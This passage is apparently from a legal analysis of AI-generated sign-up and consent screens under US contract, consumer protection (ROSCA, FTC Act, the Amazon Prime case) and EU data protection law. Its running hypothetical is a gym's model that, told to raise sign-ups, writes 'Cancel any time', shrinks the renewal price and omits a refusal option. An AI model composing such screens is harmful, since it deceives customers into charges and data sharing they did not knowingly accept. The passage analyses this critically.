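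### Why a generated screen is harder to prove

In his second ruling, Orrick called the burden of proof light. He wrote that a company "need only save an image" of its agreement pages whenever it changes their look. An AI that composes those pages may change their look for every customer, so under the same rule the company would have to save an image for each one.

Smith's declarations depend on a fixed form too. Everybody who enrolled by the same route in a given period saw the same page, so a witness who knows the page knows what the plaintiff saw. When a model generates the screen, the witness may know only the instructions the model received. Suppose the gym's engineer testifies that the instructions required a line about the terms, and that an audit found the line on 990 of 1,000 sampled screens. If the customer offers nothing in reply, a judge following *Simensky* might accept that.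 But when a company asks for arbitration, the judge has to draw reasonable inferences in the customer's favour, so a customer who swears the line was missing from her screen would probably get a trial on the point. No reported ruling seems to have tested such statistical evidence.

The gym also cannot find out what the screen said by running the model again. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same instructions can produce a different page, and the developer may have since changed or withdrawn the model. Ordinary software already causes a milder form of this problem. Eventbrite's engineers could not run pre-2019 versions of their app on the company's current systems, so the company reviewed code and interviewed staff instead. Orrick found that this established at most the wording of the old screens, not their design. But if the gym has saved the finished page,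 the model's randomness hardly matters, because a browser can display that page again without the model.

The user's device can still change how a notice looks. One failed screenshot showed dark grey text on a near-black background, which Eventbrite attributed to a dark viewing mode. Orrick thought it plausible that a notice has to be readable in both light and dark modes, but he did not decide the point because the customers had not raised it.

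### What to record

Goldman, in *If You Want an Enforceable Online Contract*, advises companies to log and date every change to a sign-up page, however small, with a screenshot and, if anything on the page moves, a video. Mitchell (2020), in *You Have to Build a Time Machine*, suggests storing an identifier for the version of the code, or of the terms, with each new account. If an AI generates the page, the code version would identify the program that called the model but not the page the model produced. InfoLawGroup's *Dark Patterns May Be The Blind Spot in Your AI Governance Playbook* advises logging the variant each user sees, which comes closer to identifying the page.

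Experian already keeps a similar record for its fixed pages, though a generated screen needs a fuller one. An opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia quotes the company's description of its databases, which store the pages a customer would have seen, the details she entered, the buttons she clicked and when she accepted the terms.

| Item to keep | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
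|---|---|---|
| Image of the whole screen as displayed | Wording, size, contrast and position of the notice | Whether a box was compulsory or a button moved |
| Page code, with the version of the app that drew it | How the boxes, buttons and links worked | What a keyboard or enlarged text hid on one phone |
| Linked terms in force at the time | What the customer would be accepting | Whether she had notice of them |
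| Model version and settings | Which system wrote the text | What it wrote on this occasion |
| Instructions to the model | What the seller asked for, including any business goal | Whether the model complied |
| User data supplied to the model | Why this customer may have got this wording | Whether the wording affected her choice |
| Time, device, screen size and display mode | Which terms applied and what fitted on the screen | Who was holding the device |
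| The click, and the state of every box | What the customer did and which label she pressed | What she understood |

The main evidence of assent is the image of the screen, the terms and the record of the click. The instructions to the AI and the user data matter more when a customer alleges that the seller engineered her assent, and they may help her more than the seller. Handing over an instruction to maximise acceptances, for example, would hurt the seller's case. A seller that deletes such records once it expects a lawsuit risks court penalties, so it needs to settle its deletion schedule beforehand.

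A record like this may also hold personal data about the customer, including her location, her purchases and the signs of hesitation that led the model to soften its wording. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and Lombardi (2026), in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, points out that a company deploying an AI to draft contracts remains responsible for how it uses such data. But the same regulation requires a business that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it, and a court can decide a dispute nearly a decade after the click, as in *Frishkorn*. One compromise is to keep the image, the terms and the click for as long as the customer could sue, and to delete the underlying profile much sooner. The seller would then be less able to explain why she saw that particular screen.

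Customers should have a copy too. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 8, a sender who inhibits a customer's ability to store or print an electronic record cannot enforce it against her. The drafters were thinking of senders who block copying to protect confidential information, and a court might not extend the rule to a screen that disappears after the click. Emailing the customer a copy would largely remove the doubt.

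### Suing as a group

Fixed screens helped StubHub, a ticket marketplace, when dozens of customers sued it. The trial court sent 48 of them to arbitration based on one checkout screen. Goldman (2023) recounts in *More Chaos in the Law of Online Contract Formation* that the Ninth Circuit then held that another group had also received sufficient notice, because their sign-in screen was nearly identical.

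Individual screens take that shortcut away from sellers as well as customers. Sellers often rely on terms that require customers to bring claims individually, as Eventbrite's did, to block class actions. A seller that cannot prove who agreed cannot enforce those terms. In the PayPal case, most of the class action can go ahead in court, according to Daily Journal's *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser* (2026). Goldman adds that even PayPal's partial win is a mixed blessing, because parallel proceedings in court and arbitration raise costs and risk inconsistent results.

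The customers would have common ground if they alleged that the seller instructed its model to play down the renewal terms, because one instruction governed every screen. They would have less if each had to show that she relied on wording that varied. Good logs would reduce this problem, because a search for "cancel any time" could identify thousands of people who had read the same false statement. The logs that protect a seller against one customer could therefore help another customer's lawyer define a class.

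### "Cancel any time"

Suppose the gym can prove what its screen said, but the screen misdescribed the deal. Above the button, the model wrote, "Free for a month, then $30 a month. Cancel any time." The notice of terms is conspicuous and correctly worded, but the linked terms require at least twelve paid months. The customer cancels after three, and the gym demands $270 for the other nine.

The slogan is realistic. When Lindsey Blackburn rejoined ClassPass in 2023, the sign-up page promised "no contracts or commitments", according to the court in *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*. The same page described the memberships as month-to-month, and the dispute was about credits, so the court did not rule on a contradiction like the gym's. No reported US decision appears to concern a contradiction between a model's summary and the linked terms. This analysis applies ordinary contract law, mostly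 as the American Law Institute sets it out in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which courts often follow.

Misrepresentation is probably the customer's best argument. She may cancel the contract if a false statement led her to agree, the statement was either fraudulent or material, and she had good reason to rely on it. Because a material false statement is enough, she need not prove that anyone at the gym meant to deceive her, which matters when a program wrote the sentence and perhaps nobody read it before she did. The gym would have difficulty denying responsibility for the words, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes a program's acts to the person using it, and a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of an airline's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

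The gym would answer that the truth was one click away. The *Frishkorn* court repeated the usual rule that failing to read online terms is no excuse, but the rule it quoted begins "Absent a showing of fraud". Under the Restatement, a customer's carelessness defeats a claim of misrepresentation only if she failed to act in good faith and in line with reasonable standards of fair dealing. Believing a plain statement next to the button hardly amounts to that, though some courts are less forgiving when a person could easily have checked. The gym must prove assent, but a customer who alleges misrepresentation generally has to prove what the screen said, and she may fail if neither side kept a copy.

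Cancelling the contract would free her from the nine months but would not give her the flexible membership she thought she was buying. She would need reformation to get that membership, meaning a court would rewrite the terms to match the promise. When only one side has misunderstood, courts usually require fraud or something close to it before they reform a contract, so she would have to show that the gym knew the sentence was false.

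The customer can also fall back on the doctrine of mistake. A party who alone misunderstood a basic assumption of the deal can escape it if the misunderstanding made the bargain seriously worse for her, she did not bear the risk of it, and the other side either had reason to know of it or caused it through its own fault. The gym's software caused this misunderstanding, but a court would still have to decide whether letting a model write the sentence unchecked counts as fault. It is harder for the customer to show that she did not bear the risk. If she knew she had not read the terms and agreed anyway, a judge may find that she accepted it.

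She might instead keep the contract and argue about its meaning. If the screen forms part of the agreement, the agreement contains both "cancel any time" and a twelve-month commitment, and courts tend to read an ambiguous standard contract against the party that drafted it. It should not matter that software chose the words, because the seller was still the one who could have made them clear. The gym would deny any ambiguity and argue that a member may give notice at any time, but the membership ends after the twelfth payment. Few people would read "cancel any time" that way on a screen that never mentions twelve months. The Restatement would also drop a term from a standard form if the drafter had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the deal had she known about the term. The gym's twelve-month commitment fits that description well, but courts have applied the rule mainly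 to insurance policies.

The gym's terms probably also include a clause making them the entire agreement and replacing any earlier statement. That clause is a serious obstacle to the customer's argument from interpretation, but a much weaker one to a claim of misrepresentation, because courts generally admit evidence that a false statement led someone to sign the document containing the clause. New York courts enforce some clauses in which a party specifically disclaims reliance on the kind of statement at issue, but they developed that rule in disputes over negotiated business deals. The gym's position is also somewhat circular. The customer accepted the terms only by pressing a button on the screen, so the gym would be relying on the screen to prove its contract while asking the court to ignore the sentence above the button.

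### Section 10 and the slip of the finger

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has an error rule that the parties cannot contract out of. West Virginia's version, set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, is typical. It covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's "electronic agent", a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. She may avoid the effect of the resulting record if the program gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of the error, she must promptly notify the other party and take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if told to. She must also not have used or benefited from what she received.

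The official comment gives the example of a buyer who types 1,000 when he wants 100. It also explains that a seller can avoid the rule by showing a confirmation screen where the buyer can catch the mistake.

The gym's customer pressed the button she meant to press, and the false sentence came from the gym's software, so she made no slip of that kind. The official comment limits the rule to errors by individuals and leaves errors by the program to the other provisions and the general law of mistake. She could argue that her misunderstanding was an error made in dealing with the program, and the words of the section might just allow that. Even then, she has had three months of classes and cannot give them back. The argument would have a chance only if she discovered the commitment before using the gym at all.

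The rule fits better when a generated button does something other than what its label suggests. In the A2UI restaurant example, a user could press "See available times" and send a booking. She would have sent a record she did not intend, with no chance to correct it, although the restaurant could still argue that the error was the program's, not hers. A confirmation screen should defeat her claim only if it describes the booking correctly. If the same model writes the confirmation and repeats its mistake, she has had no real opportunity to notice the error.

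### Whose knowledge counts when programs contract

Under the law of mistake, it matters what the other party knew, which is awkward when that party acted through a program. The leading judgment is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer Ether, another cryptocurrency, at about 10 bitcoin each whenever the exchange had few or no other orders. In April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several systems, its platform force-closed some customers' positions and bought Ether for them at that price, which Asia Law Network puts at 250 times the normal market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that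 the court, by a majority of four judges, upheld the ruling that Quoine was liable.

Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side actually knew of the other's mistake about a fundamental term. If that side merely ought to have known, a court may set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades until they had happened, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time of programming until the contract. They asked whether he had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and had acted to exploit the mistake. They found that he had not. They also held that the buyers had been mistaken about whether the platform would work, not about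 a term of the contract. The gym's customer is better placed on this last point, because a twelve-month commitment is plainly a term.

The ruling does not bind American courts, and it concerned deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what the programmer laid down. It makes sense to infer a programmer's intention from the output of such a program, but not from the output of a language model. The gym's engineer did not write "Cancel any time" and may never have imagined that the model would, so a court that looked for what he knew about that sentence might find nothing.

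Two parts of the majority's reasoning could still apply. First, the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not the exact one. An engineer who tells a model to stress flexibility without giving it the terms has reason to expect misdescriptions of roughly this sort. Second, knowledge acquired later also counts. The judges described somebody who discovers the mistake and lets the program continue to take advantage of it. A gym that received complaints about the twelve months and did the same would be close to that case.

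Lord Mance, who dissented, would have relied less on the programmer. As *Algorithmic Contracts* summarises his view, a court could set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would find it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. That test is easier to apply to text that no person wrote. A reasonable person who compared the gym's screen with its terms would see the contradiction immediately.

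The same reasoning can protect a seller. If the model offers the membership at $3 a month instead of $30, the gym is the mistaken party, and its protection depends on what the customer knew. She is a person who read the screen, so a court can examine her knowledge directly.

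## Testing the screen under US consumer protection law

A contract can bind a customer even if the seller broke the law in selling it. Contract law usually requires only a visible line stating that terms exist and that pressing the button accepts them. Consumer protection law also regulates how the seller sells, and can require the screen itself to show the price and the renewal before the seller takes the customer's card details. Regulators can enforce these duties without waiting for a customer to dispute her contract.

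The two federal statutes that matter most for subscriptions are Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers nearly all commerce, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers negative options sold online. No reported case seems to have applied either to an AI-generated consent screen.

### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A statement or omission is deceptive if it matters to the purchase and is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. A seller can therefore deceive people with a screen on which every sentence is true. Suppose the gym's page has "FREE" in the headline and "then $30 a month" in the smallest type. A reasonable person might believe she will owe nothing.

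A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The test does not require a misleading statement, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use it against companies that charge people without their authority. According to ArentFox Schiff, the FTC alleged that the game maker Epic Games used confusing buttons that made it easy for children to buy things without a parent's approval, and that it kept charging after more than a million complaints. Epic settled for almost $250 million.

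Neither test requires an intention to mislead, so the gym would breach section 5 even if its model shrank the price text for no discoverable reason. Knowledge does affect the consequences. To obtain a fine under ROSCA, the FTC must show that the seller knew its practice was unlawful, or that a reasonable person in its position would have known, so an honest mistake about the law can be a defence. The FTC still has a reason to plead ROSCA as well as section 5, because a first breach of section 5 alone generally carries no fine. To hold an executive personally liable, the FTC must show that he knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided finding out, but not that he intended to defraud anyone.

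### What ROSCA requires, step by step

ROSCA first requires the seller to provide text that clearly and conspicuously discloses all material terms before obtaining a customer's billing information. The Act does not define "clearly" or "conspicuously". In the FTC's case against Amazon, the leading one on ROSCA, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington took "clear" to mean reasonably understandable and "conspicuous" to mean readily noticeable (*Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2024). It also compared the disclosure with everything else on the page.

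The word "text" may be a problem for generated screens. A model instructed, like Google's prototype, to favour visual features over long text might turn the renewal terms into a timeline with a row of coins. No court seems to have ruled on such a design, but the gym would have difficulty arguing that it counts as text.

The seller must then obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging her. The Amazon court borrowed its test for consent from the contract cases, so a click counts only if a reasonable consumer would know that pressing the button enrols her. She must also know the material terms of the renewal, and poor disclosure of those terms is evidence that her consent was not informed.

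Finally, the seller must provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington adopted Amazon's own definition of "simple" as "readily understood or performed". A California court had earlier ruled against MyLife.com, which let customers cancel only by phone and only after an agent had taken them through a six-part sales script.

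Amazon argued that the Act did not apply to Prime because a member agrees once, at sign-up, to pay repeatedly, so her later silence accepts nothing. The judge disagreed, reasoning that a member who may cancel at any time in effect makes a new contract with each payment by staying silent. By the same reasoning, the gym's free month would be a negative option.

The FTC and state attorneys general enforce ROSCA, and violating it automatically violates section 5. Customers cannot sue under ROSCA, so most of the law on it comes from government cases and settlements.

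### How Amazon signed people up for Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, a membership that includes fast delivery and streaming. The main page in dispute interrupted shoppers on their way to the checkout. One version had a large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery" beside a plain blue link, "No thanks, I do not want fast, FREE delivery". Shoppers had to choose one to continue. Pressing the button enrolled them in a free trial immediately, with no confirmation page, even if they never finished their purchase. Small print at the bottom of the page stated that the membership would cost $12.99 a month after the trial until they cancelled.

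According to the court's 2025 order, Amazon personalised this page based on each customer's past dealings with the company, eligibility for Prime and basket contents. The case is therefore a fairly close precedent for an AI-generated consent screen, though the versions in evidence share one basic design.

In May 2024, Judge John Chun refused to dismiss the case. He thought a reasonable shopper might take the orange button for a choice of shipping speed, or for the only way to the checkout. Amazon pointed out that its audiobook company, Audible, had won a case over almost identical disclosures. The judge distinguished that case because Audible's wording appeared above the button, on the page where customers entered their card details, and because those customers had come to sign up for Audible, not to buy something else. A seller can therefore give its model approved renewal wording and still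 break the law if the model moves that wording below the button or into the checkout for another product.

Leaving Prime took longer than joining. Amazon called its online cancellation process Iliad, and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. After starting the process, a member had to confirm on three successive pages. The first had a button labelled "Cancel My Benefits", but clicking it did not cancel them. Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, but American members did not see the new label until October 2022. In March 2023 Amazon cut the process to two pages.

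### The 2025 ruling on when Amazon took the card

On 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge Chun ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA's rule on timing. Amazon took a shopper's card details on one page, or already had them on file, and disclosed the terms of Prime on the next. Amazon argued that it disclosed the terms before it obtained consent to *use* the card for Prime. The judge held that ROSCA requires a seller to disclose the terms before it *obtains* the card details. In his 2024 order, he had rejected the objection that customers would have to retype their card numbers. A seller may offer to fill in a stored card, but only after disclosing the terms.

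This part of the ruling shows most clearly that the contract test and the statute can give different results. A shopper who had read every word about Prime, wanted it and knowingly pressed the button would have a valid contract, but Amazon would still have broken the law in selling it to her, whatever the wording and colours of her page. This makes timing unusually easy for a regulator to prove against a business that uses a generator. The order of the pages is often set in ordinary code, so one finding could cover every customer who went through them.

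The judge left the remaining questions to a jury. On clarity, the FTC pointed to a checkout page that called Prime "FREE" four times and promised "no commitments", while Amazon had expert evidence that its design made people more likely to notice the terms. On consent, the FTC had survey evidence that customers had enrolled without meaning to, while Amazon had evidence that shoppers understand what an orange "Start your Prime FREE trial" button does. Both sides also had studies of the cancellation process. Amazon settled before the jury decided, so no court made a final ruling on whether the Prime pages were unclear or the cancellation process was too hard to use.

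### The executives

The FTC also sued three Amazon executives. A person is liable for a company's breach of section 5 if they took part in it or had authority to control it, and also had one of the states of mind described above. Judge Chun held that no reasonable jury could clear Neil Lindsay or Jamil Ghani, who had run Prime, of personal liability for any violations Amazon committed. Lindsay's liability began in 2017 and Ghani's in October 2019.

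Both men testified that they had not meant to break the law, but the judge gave this little weight because they had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems. He also rejected the arguments that several teams shared control of Prime and that the two men had not set up the original pages. The case against Russell Grandinetti was weaker. He had attended a 2019 meeting about people who signed up without knowing it, but the Prime organisation did not report to him until 2021, and the judge left his liability to the jury. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that Grandinetti was not part of the settlement and that the case against him ended with it.

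The FTC alleged that in 2020 a team at Amazon turned the decline link into a "No thanks" button, moved the price out of the terms and conditions, and put "Prime" or "Free Trial" on the sign-up button. Subscriptions then fell, according to the FTC, and Lindsay and Ghani decided to reverse the changes. A gym that lets software keep whichever generated screens win the most sign-ups has automated that decision. The software would probably discard clearer screens because they reduce sign-ups, without any manager having to look at them. A manager who receives complaints and leaves such a system running would be in a position much like Lindsay's, although no court has yet applied the test to such a case.

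### The settlement

Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that Amazon settled two days after opening arguments, and that neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, and said the penalty was only the third it had obtained under ROSCA.

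Because Amazon could not know which members had meant to join, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) used their later behaviour as a proxy. Customers who joined through one of the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025, and used Prime's benefits no more than three times in any twelve months, got back up to $51 without filing a claim. People who had used up to ten benefits could apply if they had joined by accident or had tried and failed to cancel. Any leftover money goes back to Amazon.

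The order also prescribes parts of the screen. Amazon must provide a clear button for declining, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". The sign-up button must refer to Prime, and the sign-up page must state the price and use the word "renews" or a similar word. Members must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. The disclosure requirements also bind Lindsay and Ghani personally. These duties last ten years, and Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule* predicts that they will shape Amazon's operations throughout.

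The settlement's terms bind only Amazon and set no precedent, but they are the best available guide to what the FTC wants from a subscription page. Amazon must also keep detailed records of every iteration of its sign-up and cancellation pages, according to National Law Review. If a model composed a new Prime page for each shopper, each page would arguably be an iteration that Amazon must record.

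### Genesis Tech and the screens before the checkout

On 2 June 2026 the FTC filed its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against Genesis Tech, a group of companies operating through Cyprus, Ukraine and Delaware. A federal court in California had temporarily halted the business by the time the FTC announced the case on 17 June. The defendants are 15 companies and eight individuals. Their products include fitness apps, a self-help course for attention problems, a PDF editor and Nebula, which sells horoscopes and chats with psychics. The FTC says five of the products brought in nearly $250 million worldwide between early 2023 and mid-2025.

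PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that became $45 a month, and a personality quiz that ended with a form for card details. Nebula allegedly advertised a personalised reading for $5, with a charge of $45 every 30 days in the fine print. PDF Guru allegedly told people they were paying a small one-time fee to download a document, and put the subscription terms in what PYMNTS calls less prominent text. The FTC also alleges that the companies charged some customers twice, added products without asking, and kept billing people who had cancelled. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

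The law firm Davis+Gilbert concludes from the complaint that a seller may be liable even if the last screen discloses everything clearly, if earlier messages suggested a single small payment. That is the FTC's theory, not a ruling, but it follows from a test that considers the circumstances as a whole. Under this theory, a gym could fix the wording of its payment page in advance and still deceive a customer if its chatbot had told her, during a ten-minute conversation before checkout, that trying the gym "costs nothing".

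### The federal rule that fell, and the state laws that remain

The FTC has had a Negative Option Rule since 1973, but it covers only plans under which a seller periodically sends goods unless the customer declines them in advance. In October 2024 the agency extended it to most subscriptions. Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* sets out the four main requirements:

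- Sellers could not misrepresent material facts.
- They had to disclose the important terms immediately next to the button or box that recorded consent.
- They had to obtain consent to the renewal separately from the rest of the transaction, and keep proof of it for three years.
- Cancelling had to be at least as easy as signing up.

The gym's single button would have violated the separate consent requirement, whatever its label. But in July 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole amended rule because the FTC had skipped a legally required preliminary cost-benefit analysis. The court did not hold that the rule's requirements were unlawful.

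The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with a notice seeking comments until 13 April on whether and how to write a new rule. According to FTC figures reported in Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, complaints rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. The FTC also asked whether it is unfair to offer a discount to a customer who is trying to cancel. An AI system could tailor such offers to each customer and keep producing new ones. The notice created no duties, and the FTC does not appear to have proposed a rule since. The previous attempt took about five years from first notice to final rule.

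Enforcement has continued in the meantime. Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees* reports that in August 2026 the bill-payment company Doxo and two co-founders reached a $2.1 million settlement of claims about misleading fees and advertising. On 2 October the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer under ROSCA and other laws, partly for allegedly failing to explain properly how to cancel its automatic refills, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026).

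Many states have automatic-renewal laws, and some are more exact than ROSCA. California requires sellers to present the renewal terms before the customer completes the purchase and in visual proximity to the request for consent. To be "clear and conspicuous", the terms must be in larger type than the text around them, or in contrasting type, font or colour, or set off by symbols or other marks, in a way that clearly calls attention to them. Since July 2025, California has also required sellers to obtain express affirmative consent to the renewal terms and keep proof of it for at least three years. Oregon requires an acknowledgement, such as an email, that tells the customer about an easy way to cancel. New York City announced a click-to-cancel rule in July 2026, though Bode (2026), in *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*, doubts that cities and states will put enough money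 into enforcement. Because the lawful wording varies by place, a generator that serves the whole country needs the customer's location before it composes the screen.

### California's rules on privacy choices

The California Consumer Privacy Act directly regulates deceptive design, which it calls "dark patterns". The term covers any interface designed or manipulated with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent.

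The Act often allows a business to use a customer's personal data until she objects, so in many cases the business does not need her consent. It does need her consent, for example, to resume selling her data or sharing it for targeted advertising after she has opted out.

When a business needs consent, the state's regulations require plain language and symmetrical choices. The path to the more private option must not be longer or harder than the path to the less private one. A banner that offers only "Accept All" and "More Information" fails because accepting takes one step and refusing takes more. Businesses also must not offer separate choices only as a bundle.

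Under the regulations, an interface that substantially impairs choice is a dark pattern even if nobody planned it. The business's intent is a factor, but it carries less weight than the effect. ArentFox Schiff explains that it counts against a business if it learns of the effect and does not correct it, or deliberately avoids learning of it. Blaming the model for a generated screen is therefore a weak defence at launch, and a much weaker one after users have complained.

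In March 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency fined the carmaker American Honda $632,500, partly for breaking the symmetry rule. Visitors to Honda's website needed two steps to turn off advertising cookies but only one to allow them all, so one extra click can be enough for a violation. The fine also covered other violations, such as demanding too much information from people who wanted to opt out, so it does not establish the penalty for an unequal pair of buttons alone.

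### One generated checkout, tested

Suppose the gym gives its model a correct list of facts. The first month is free, the membership then renews at $30 a month until the customer cancels, and she can cancel in the app under "Membership". The gym also wants to share her location with advertisers, which she has previously refused. The model's instructions are to keep the page short and to increase sign-ups. It generates this screen, from top to bottom:

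- a headline, "Your first month is free. No commitment."
- "Paying with Visa ending 4417", a card she used last year for a day pass
- the sentence "By pressing Start my free month, you agree to the Terms of Use", in readable type with an underlined link
- a large button, "Start my free month"
- "then $30/mo", in small grey type
- "Share my location with partners for better offers?", with the buttons "Yes" and "Learn more"

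| Rule | What the model did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Kept the notice next to the button, in matching words | The terms probably bind her |
| Section 5, deception | Enlarged "free" and added "No commitment", while shrinking the price | Probably deceptive |
| Section 5, unfairness | Led her towards charges she does not expect | Depends on how much people lose and how easily they could have noticed |
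| ROSCA, content of the disclosure | Shortened "renews at $30 a month until you cancel" to "then $30/mo" | Probably a breach, since the renewal has gone and the price is hard to see |
| ROSCA, timing | Put the stored card above the price and gave her no choice of card afterwards | A breach under the Amazon ruling, even if she understood everything |
| ROSCA, consent to the charge | Named only the free month on the button | Probably no express informed consent to the $30 |
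| ROSCA, simple cancellation | Left out how to cancel | Evidence of a breach, though an easy route in the app might answer it |
| California's renewal law | Put what remained of the renewal terms in small grey type | Probably a breach |
| California's privacy rules | Offered "Yes" but no "No" | Probably no valid consent to sharing her location |

A copy-editor might make any of these edits to improve a page about something else. None adds a plainly false sentence, except perhaps "No commitment", which is arguably true of a membership she can cancel at any time. The whole screen could therefore pass a check for false statements. It could also pass review by a lawyer who looked only at the terms notice, the one part the model didn't change.

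Other customers might get a lawful screen, but even a low error rate could leave the gym with many violations. In the Amazon case, Judge Chun held that a new ROSCA claim arises with each unlawful charge. If one screen in a hundred omits the renewal, 100,000 sign-ups produce about 1,000 affected customers, and each time the gym charges one of them, it commits a new violation.

Deception under section 5 is less certain, because it is unclear which group the misled customers should be compared with. Amazon argued that the FTC had to show that a significant minority of reasonable customers were misled, and that the number who had joined unknowingly was small compared with all Prime members. The FTC answered that the right comparison was with people who had signed up through the disputed pages. The judge did not need to decide between them. The choice could settle the gym's case, because a thousand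 misled customers are one per cent of everyone who signed up but could be nearly all of those who saw the faulty screen.

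## Testing the screen under European Union law

Suppose the gym opens branches in Europe, where it charges €30 a month. National law still decides most questions about how a contract is formed, so courts in Paris and Berlin could disagree about whether a customer accepted the linked terms. EU law covers her consent to the use of her data and her agreement to pay, which she gives with the same click. The gym cannot rely on her consent to the data use if it is invalid, and the contract does not bind her if the payment button has the wrong label.

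The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, does not appear to have ruled on a consent screen that an AI composed for one user. But its rulings on fixed screens and paper forms are strict enough to make many inferences about AI-composed screens fairly safe.

### Consent to the use of data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a business to use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds, such as consent. The gym doesn't need consent to pass a customer's card number to its bank, because it cannot take the payment otherwise. It very probably does need consent to share her location with advertisers. She must give that consent by a statement or a clear affirmative act, and it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The gym must be able to prove that she consented, and she must be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave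 it.

In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice examined an online lottery whose entry page had two checkboxes. Entrants had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them, to take part. The organiser had already ticked the second, which allowed tracking for advertising through cookies, small files that identify a browser. The court held that leaving a box ticked is not consent, since the user may not have read the accompanying text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies either, because consent must relate to the particular use of data. The court did not decide whether a company may make consent to advertising a condition of entry.

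*Orange Romania* (2020) dealt with proof of consent. A phone company kept copies of its customers' identity documents, and its contracts included a clause saying they had agreed to this. The court held that the company had to show that each customer had actively agreed after receiving clear information. A signed contract did not show this if sales staff had ticked the box before the customer signed, if the wording could mislead customers into thinking they had to agree to get a phone contract, or if anyone who refused had to complete an extra form.

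### The same elements on a screen written for one person

On the gym's generated checkout, consent to location sharing would not be freely given, because the page had no way to refuse. After *Orange Romania*, even a working refusal may not be enough if it takes extra effort. A screen is harder to judge if it offers a straightforward "No" but a model has tailored the question to the customer. The GDPR does not stop a company from trying to persuade her to agree. Presumably, tailored pressure can at some point leave her no genuine choice, but the court has not said when.

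The single button "Start my free month" fails because it is not specific. By the reasoning in *Planet49*, starting a membership is not consent to location sharing, just as entering a lottery was not consent to cookies. The gym needs a separate question for each purpose, but a model told to keep the page short will tend to merge them. One "Yes" to "Use my location for class tips and partner offers" is probably not valid consent to both.

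For her consent to be informed, she must know at least who will use the data and for what purpose. The gym must also tell her beforehand that she can withdraw her consent. In *Planet49*, the court required the site to state how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could access them. The danger is that a model could remove required details while making the text friendlier. If it replaces the names of eleven advertising companies with "partners", the sentence is easier to read but gives her less information, though a link to the full list might solve the problem.

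Changing the wording of a consent screen also changes what the user permits. Suppose a gym's model asks one customer to share her location "for class tips" and another "for offers from partners". The gym may use each woman's location only for the purpose shown on her own screen, so its database must record which purpose she accepted, not just that she consented.

Whether consent is unambiguous can depend on a detail of the page code, such as whether a box starts empty. A model that writes the code also decides this, and if it ticks the box in advance for one user in a hundred, those users' consent is clearly invalid under *Planet49*. In a chat, it may be unclear what the user agreed to. If somebody types "sounds good" after a gym's message about class times, prices and location sharing, the gym could hardly show that she meant to accept location sharing.

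The gym has to prove consent for each user separately. For a generated screen, it must have kept the exact question each person answered, in the same record that would prove the wording in a contract dispute. A log entry showing that the software always asks for consent would be about as weak a proof as the clause in Orange Romania's contracts.

Withdrawing consent is a practical problem because a generated screen disappears after the click, and the model may never compose the same control again. A user who agreed with one tap needs a way to withdraw that is about as quick. The gym will probably have to put that control somewhere permanent, such as the app's settings.

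### Cookies, and what the model knows before it asks

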